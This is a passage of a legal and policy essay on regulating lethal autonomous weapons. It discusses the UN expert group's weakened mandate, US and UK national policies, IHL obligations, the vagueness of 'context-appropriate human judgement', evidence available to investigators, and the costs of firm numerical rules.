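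States agreed to "develop" an instrument after some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts have two years and may recommend that the result become a binding protocol, but they do not have to. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributed the weaker outcome to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States, Russia and Israel. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, nevertheless called the agreement a significant achievement and said that a binding instrument was still possible, Anews reported.

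As critics say, "develop" commits states to less, because a mandate to negotiate a protocol would have settled the aim in advance. But the practical difference may be fairly small. The experts can write the same provisions under either verb and would need consensus either way, and even a completed protocol would bind only the states that consented to it. Delay may be the bigger problem, since armed forces will buy and use more of these weapons before anyone knows whether the instrument will be law.

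### National policies

Some governments have given their own forces instructions. US Directive 3000.09, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", also requires weapons to complete engagements within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, and to stop or seek further input if they cannot. A munition that left the valley to search the next village would not meet this requirement. Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but the directive exempts some systems that operators supervise, including ship defences against incoming missiles.

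The directive is closer to situational judgement than the American legal argument is. It requires human judgement and limits on the weapon, but doesn't require an operator to watch the weapon continuously. However, it is an internal policy, which the department can change without a treaty or a vote in Congress. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Breaking the directive would not by itself violate IHL.

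British policy since 2022 has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The phrase means much the same as the one the expert group later used and dropped, and it leaves British forces to decide what involvement each context requires. It too is a policy that a later government could replace.

### What binds whom today

A British commander who launches the munition over the valley must comply with Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, because the United Kingdom is a party to it. Australia, Austria, Germany, Mexico and Russia are also parties. Article 36 also requires the British government to have carried out a legal review of the munition.

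A Turkish or American commander has no such treaty duty, since neither state has joined the Protocol. Both must still follow the customary rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions, which require them to consider whether civilians may be on the road and to take feasible steps to spare them. These rules are the minimum for a state that rejects every new instrument, though the two governments may dispute how far particular wording in the Protocol reflects custom. The American commander must also obey Directive 3000.09, as an order from the department.

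None of these commanders has an express duty to watch the munition for two hours, although the duty to take feasible precautions may require them to watch for some of that time or to use a munition with a radio link. Existing law already requires human judgement about an attack with an autonomous weapon, and the better reading is that this judgement must concern the particular attack. The law does not specify how long the search may last, how old the commander's information may be or how quickly a recall must take effect.

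## The objection that the standard is too vague

Critics call situational judgement too vague to secure compliance with IHL because it doesn't supply the figures that existing law leaves out, such as a maximum search time. Their objection combines four claims: that governments will read the words differently, that users can cite "context" to lower the requirement when it is inconvenient, that nobody can check afterwards whether a person really judged, and that nothing guarantees compliance without a firm rule. Each claim needs its own test, because a footnote might settle a difference of interpretation but would not show what a commander was thinking.

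### Different readings of the same words

Varella records that at the May 2025 consultation, Russia called "context-appropriate human judgement and control" subjective and open to different interpretations. The United States said that states had read such terms differently in earlier debates, and that treating judgement and control as a single standard gave them more room to do so. South Korea shared this concern and wanted a footnote or a one-page explanation if the phrase stayed. According to a UN transcript from 2025, Australia considered the main rival phrase, "meaningful human control", vague too, and accepted "context-appropriate" only as a pragmatic compromise.

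The critics are right about the facts. Australia and South Africa disagree about whether limits set before launch count as control, so they could accept the same wording and train their officers quite differently.

The critics may not want a more precise standard. The United States told the consultation that clarity would come from stating the legal rules and the specific measures that implement them. But when the expert group debated a list of such measures in September 2026, Israel said that it, the United States and South Korea did not understand the list as a set of requirements for every situation. According to the same UN transcript, China objected to the word "responsible" in "responsible chain of command" as subjective. It also found the limits on scale, duration and area too restrictive, and wanted to keep only the limit on types of target. Russia wants each state to choose its own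 forms of control, which would produce more of the variation it complains about. A government may consistently reject both a general phrase and a binding list, but it can't then claim to want a clearer standard.

Article 36 replied in May 2025 that such phrases are an "overarching shorthand" for the human element, and that more specific obligations give them substance. The United States answered that a shorthand would confuse the debate. Article 36 has the stronger argument. "Roadworthy" is also vague, but an inspector with a list of tests for brakes, tyres and lights can apply it without much trouble. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* describes how the chair of the expert group moved the phrase from the part of the draft on existing IHL to the part on obligations specific to these weapons. That move made the connection between the phrase and the specific obligations easier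 to see.

Article 36's reply shows that the phrase has content, because it is shorthand for a list, but not that the list is precise. *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the 'rolling text'*, Article 36's comments on an earlier draft, identifies a large gap, because that draft did not clearly require users to understand the weapon and its potential effects where they would use it. The ICRC pointed out that the later list also has no thresholds for area or time.

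Austria proposed an annex with examples of best practice. If it listed the ship's gun on the open sea as an acceptable use and a six-hour search over a town as an unacceptable one, allies who disagreed about the valley could at least argue about which example the valley case resembled more. Hard cases would be difficult to get into the annex. Governments would probably resist any example that classed a weapon they already own as unacceptable, and best practices describe what a careful force does, which may be well above the legal minimum.

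More technical terms do not necessarily avoid the problem. *Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025) describes how states argued over whether an autonomous weapon must be able to "identify" a target, then discovered that they meant different things by the word. Some meant recognising an object that matches a target profile. Others seemed to mean developing the profile itself. Many autonomous weapons cannot do that, so the group's description would have excluded them under the second reading. The chair responded with wording from the ICRC that explained the term in a separate subparagraph. Some delegations still had concerns, but the episode suggests that states can narrow a difference of interpretation once they have found it.

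Austria warned during the same session that a poor definition, adopted only to reach consensus, could damage the subject "for decades or even centuries". "Centuries" is an exaggeration, but a bad definition may be harder to correct than an open term, because any state whose weapons it exempts has a reason to defend it.

IHL already relies on open terms such as "excessive" and "feasible". Ukraine told the expert group in September 2026 that leaving a term undefined can be a deliberate strategy, provided that states choose it "with our eyes open". It also mentioned the "reasonable military commander" standard, which it traced to the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Under that standard, a court considers what a reasonable commander would have decided with the same information, and it doesn't need preset numbers of acceptable deaths to do so.

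The comparison is limited because armed forces have had decades to develop manuals, training and legal advice on "excessive" and "feasible", and have nothing comparable for "control and human judgement". They also still disagree about the older terms. But situational judgement takes most of its content from distinction, proportionality and precautions, and to that extent it is no vaguer than they are. The one open question it adds is whether the commander must remain able to act on a new judgement after launch. Governments disagree on this point, as the dispute over readings A and B shows, and experience with "feasible" will not settle it.

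### Context as an excuse

If the enemy starts jamming radio signals in the valley, a commander might reason that less control is appropriate there because more is impossible. Human Rights Watch wants the level of control to determine the contexts in which a weapon may be used, so it would conclude that the commander should not use the munition in the valley if the jamming prevents adequate control.

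The worry is realistic because some states value the word "context" for the flexibility it gives them. Finland called "context-appropriate" a "necessary caveat" to the words "human control", according to the UN transcript from 2025. In September 2026 Israel asked the group to add measures taken before use to the list of contextual factors. Nigeria, by contrast, wanted language to prevent nominal or ineffective human involvement from counting as control.

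In May 2025, Ireland gave a more demanding account of context. It said that systems on the open sea might require less direct control than systems in populated areas, and that people must exercise more judgement where targets are harder to distinguish. It also counted the weapon's predictability and its ability to comply reliably with the rules on attacks as part of the context. On this account, more control and judgement are required when the danger to people protected by the law is greater.

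That suggests context may justify less supervision if it makes an unlawful strike less likely, but not merely because it makes supervision harder. An empty sea meets this condition, but jamming and a shortage of operators do not. The ship's gun therefore qualifies for less supervision on the open sea, but not necessarily in a harbour.

The law already takes military need into account, which answers a commander who objects that the ship could sink if the crew leaves the gun off. Saving the ship is part of the military advantage in the proportionality assessment, and the crew has to take only feasible precautions. Counting the same need again as "context" would give it more weight than the rules on attacks do.

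Human Rights Watch's argument is also incomplete. If the level of control determines which contexts are acceptable, someone has to fix that level first, and "at the time of attack, not long before" does not fix it. Situational judgement can supply a minimum by requiring that the user be able to judge every reasonably foreseeable strike lawful. If the user cannot do this, whatever the reason, the context is unacceptable. The claim that users can lower the requirement therefore succeeds against the phrase "context-appropriate" alone, which contains no minimum, but is much weaker against a standard that includes one. A careless user can still be too optimistic about what is foreseeable.

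### What an investigator could establish

Now suppose the munition mistakes a combine harvester for a troop carrier and kills the driver. An investigator could examine several kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it could establish | What it might leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Limits set before launch | The area, duration, target profile and number of strikes | Whether the commander chose them for this valley or kept the default settings |
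| Information held at activation | Which traffic figures and patrol reports were available, and how old they were | Whether the commander read them |
| Training records and manuals | Whether anyone had taught the commander that harvesters can match the profile | Whether the commander remembered |
| The weapon's logs | Its position, sensor readings and the time of the match | Why the software treated a harvester as a match |
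| Radio messages and link records | When the patrol reported the harvester, and whether a recall could have arrived in time | What the commander would have done with an earlier report |

The messages may be the most useful. If the patrol reported the harvester at 2:31 and the munition dived at 2:50, the commander had nineteen minutes to call it off. If the report arrived ten seconds before the dive, the investigator should concentrate on the decision to launch.

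Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022), in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, think that digital logs and audits could make it easier to trace a violation to the people who made the decisions. But they warn that opaque artificial intelligence and unpredictable behaviour could make it harder, and that nobody yet understands the overall effect well.

A munition that explodes may also destroy its log, so a weapon that sends nothing back in flight will probably leave the least evidence. An outside investigator may also receive the log without the software needed to interpret it. Before the expert group adopted its report, Türkiye stated that nothing in the report should be read as requiring states to share source code or training data, according to the United Nations transcript.

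Even complete records cannot establish what a commander thought. One commander might study the afternoon traffic and choose a two-hour search, while another copies yesterday's settings without looking at the map. If both had the same reports on file, the records of the two launches could be identical.

An investigator can learn more from a series of launches than from one. If a commander used the two-hour maximum for all of the last forty launches, over farms, villages and bare hills, it is hard to believe that anyone assessed each place. Written reasons, such as those in Devitt's advance control directive, would also help, since forty copies of one paragraph would be strong evidence that nobody was exercising judgement. A commander who knows this can vary the wording, but would have to check what was in each area to make the reasons convincing.

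Whether the attack was lawful depends less on the commander's private thoughts than this objection assumes. If no reasonable commander with those traffic figures would have launched, the attack was unlawful even if this one sincerely believed otherwise. The breach that would escape detection is one in which a commander exercises no judgement but happens to choose sensible limits. This is wrong, as it is wrong for a driver to close their eyes for a moment on an empty road, but the law usually has to tolerate leaving such breaches undetected.

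An investigator may not need to blame one individual either, because a state is responsible for breaches by any agent whose conduct is attributable to it. But Bo and colleagues note that it may be hard to establish where a breach occurred when many people share the work. In the valley, a tester may have left harvesters out of the trials, an official may have cut the warning from the manual, and the commander may have failed to ask. It may also be unclear whether a harmful accident was a breach.

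Criminal liability is the hardest part. According to Bo and colleagues, a person could be guilty of a war crime if they used the weapon intending to attack protected people or objects, or knowing that it would cause excessive civilian harm. A commander who expected an 11% chance of hitting a civilian vehicle had neither that intention nor that knowledge. They may have been reckless, but lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough. Bo and colleagues add that the war crime of indiscriminate attacks has no international definition, and that failing to take precautions is not in itself a crime under international law. So the commander might have broken IHL without committing a war crime that a court could establish.

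A prosecutor could prove intent more easily if the weapon were a rifle, because aiming at a visible civilian is itself evidence of intent. The commander of an autonomous weapon never aimed at the driver of the harvester. A firm rule would not solve this problem, because proof that a search lasted forty minutes when the limit was thirty would not show that the commander meant to kill anyone. States could make it an offence to exceed the limit, which would be easy to prove, but this would be a different and presumably lesser offence.

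Continuous supervision doesn't avoid the difficulty either. Investigators can establish from a duty roster that an operator sat at the console, and from the log that the operator pressed nothing, but neither record shows whether the operator was looking. Still, the claim that nobody can check is too strong, because investigators can check most of the facts that determine whether an attack was lawful, though they will often be unable to prove intent.

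Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) goes further and argues that meaningful responsibility is possible only with meaningful human control. This claim is too strong, since a commander who launches a weapon knowing they cannot control it is responsible for that choice.

### The deleted wording

Language in an earlier draft by the expert group would have made some of this easier. It called on states to ensure that the weapons' effects were "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to those responsible for their use. At a consultation in 2026, Human Rights Watch complained that the group's draft no longer contained this language and asked the group to restore it, because it considered these qualities essential to meaningful control.

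For a while the complaint seemed to have worked. In August 2026 the ICRC described a paragraph of the July draft report as requiring predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. In its 1 September statement, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked states to preserve the restored provisions.

Two days later, according to the UN transcript, the chair said that some delegations did not consider the terms in one paragraph to be agreed under IHL or to have a shared interpretation. He did not list the terms, but the paragraph appears to be the same one. He kept it because many other delegations valued it, and added an explanation of what the concepts required. Armenia still welcomed the draft's safeguards on reliability that day.

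The terms were deleted the following night, if Human Rights Watch's account of the final report is right. Outsiders could not check this immediately because, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), the text was not yet public when the Dutch foreign minister announced the agreement. In his summary a week later, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, the chair used none of the four terms, which is consistent with their deletion.

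The requirement that people can understand the weapon replaces some of what the group lost. It covers most of "predictable", because a commander who understands what the munition will do in the valley can largely predict its effects. It doesn't cover "reliable", because a commander can understand a weapon that fails one time in five. "Traceable" is probably the greatest loss for an investigator, who needs to connect a strike with particular settings, data and decisions. "Explainable" might be implied, depending on how much detail understanding requires.

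The old wording would still have left some vagueness, since "adequately" is as open as "appropriate" and the duty concerned the weapon's users, not outside investigators. Still, the delegations' objection that these terms lacked a shared interpretation is odd. The terms were among the specific obligations that were supposed to spell out what the general phrase meant, and the chair had just offered to explain them. In November the ICRC again urged states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons, Anews reported.

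### What a firm rule would cost

Legal theorists distinguish rules from standards. Lawmakers decide in advance what a rule requires, as when they set a speed limit of thirty miles an hour. A standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, leaves that decision to whoever applies it in each case. Rules are easier to teach, follow and check, but they take more work to draft. Because drafters cannot foresee every situation, a rule will also forbid some harmless conduct and permit some dangerous conduct.

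Suppose a treaty limited every autonomous search to thirty minutes. An investigator could easily verify compliance by reading the timer setting. But the rule would forbid a two-hour search of an uninhabited island for unmanned radars that switch on only briefly. It would also permit a thirty-minute search over the town, where the chance of hitting a civilian vehicle would be about 18% on the invented figures used earlier.

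No other time limit would work for both places. Cutting the risk in the town to 1% would require a limit of about ninety seconds, which would make the munition useless over the island. A commander could also get round the limit by launching four munitions one after another, each for thirty minutes.

A more elaborate rule might limit the expected number of errors without limiting the duration. That would allow the long search over the island and forbid the one over the town. But the commander would have to estimate the traffic and the munition's error rate, and a commander keen to launch could choose low estimates. The rule would look precise but still depend on the commander's judgement. It would also leave out bystanders near a genuine carrier unless the drafters added a further calculation for them.

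A firm duty to keep the weapon stoppable has similar drawbacks. Finland objected to Ireland's proposed wording, arguing that every weapon has a point after which nobody can abort the attack. If a treaty required a person to be able to stop an autonomous weapon at every moment until impact, it would rule out weapons whose users had taken every sensible precaution. Requiring this only until ten seconds before impact would be too strict for a ship's gun facing a missile three seconds away, and too lax for a weapon over the town, where a report takes five minutes to arrive.

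The claim that compliance needs a firm rule is wrong as it stands. No rule guarantees that people will follow it, and a commander who obeys the thirty-minute limit over the town may still violate IHL. A better version of the claim is that tired or frightened people find it harder to argue their way around a numerical limit than around a general phrase. Human Rights Watch's example gives this some support, since a complete ban on cluster munitions would at least have made the breach obvious when forces fired them into towns.

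Firm rules are justified, despite their drawbacks, where situations are similar, exceptions are few and a mistake is grave. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people meets these conditions fairly well. It would forbid the occasional harmless use, such as a sentry gun on a fenced strip, but would spare commanders a judgement they could rarely make reliably. The valley case does not meet them, because a difference in traffic, weather or the enemy's choice of vehicle may change the answer. According to the Article 36 comments on the 2024 draft, there is wide support for prohibiting some weapons and regulating the rest. That division seems right, with firm rules for weapons that would almost always fail the standard and the standard itself for the others.

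### Ways to make the standard more precise

Several proposals would make the standard clearer without setting a single numerical limit for every case. In September 2026, the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security and Utrecht University suggested that the text name "those who plan or decide upon an attack" as the people who must be able to anticipate the weapon's effects. They also wanted people to assess what the law requires "in specific operational circumstances". These changes would rule out relying on the engineers' judgement alone, but they would not settle how long an assessment remains valid.

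Bangladesh warned that expressions such as "can limit" and "taking into account" might turn essential safeguards into options. Replacing them with clear duties would reduce flexibility only slightly, since a rule could require a state to set a time limit for every attack but let it choose a different limit each time.

Human Rights Watch also wanted an explicit ban on weapons that inherently lack meaningful or context-appropriate control. Such a ban would apply the standard to the design of weapons as well as their use, although drafters would still have to explain when a lack of control is inherent. Bo and colleagues recommended that states specify the knowledge, intent and care they expect from each person involved, from developers to commanders. If the official who summarises the test results had an express duty to report the problem with harvesters, an investigator would know whose conduct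 to examine.

A state could also set a default limit that commanders may exceed if they record their reasons. It might allow thirty minutes wherever civilians may be present, and require a senior officer to read a written assessment of the area before approving anything longer. It could combine this with Norway's idea of renewed authorisation, so that the munition stopped unless someone extended its permission. The island search could then last two hours, and the commander in the valley would have to explain in writing why thirty minutes was not enough. In the town, the general duty to judge each strike would still apply, so staying within the default limit would not be enough to permit a strike.

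The main risk is that exceptions become routine. If senior officers approved every request for one, the limit would have no practical effect. But inspectors can measure the approval rate, and a state could set a different default for each type of weapon and revise it after accidents. States could put such defaults in military manuals now, before the expert group finishes its work. They would still need to agree on whether a commander must be able to recall the weapon, because a default time limit does not settle that question.
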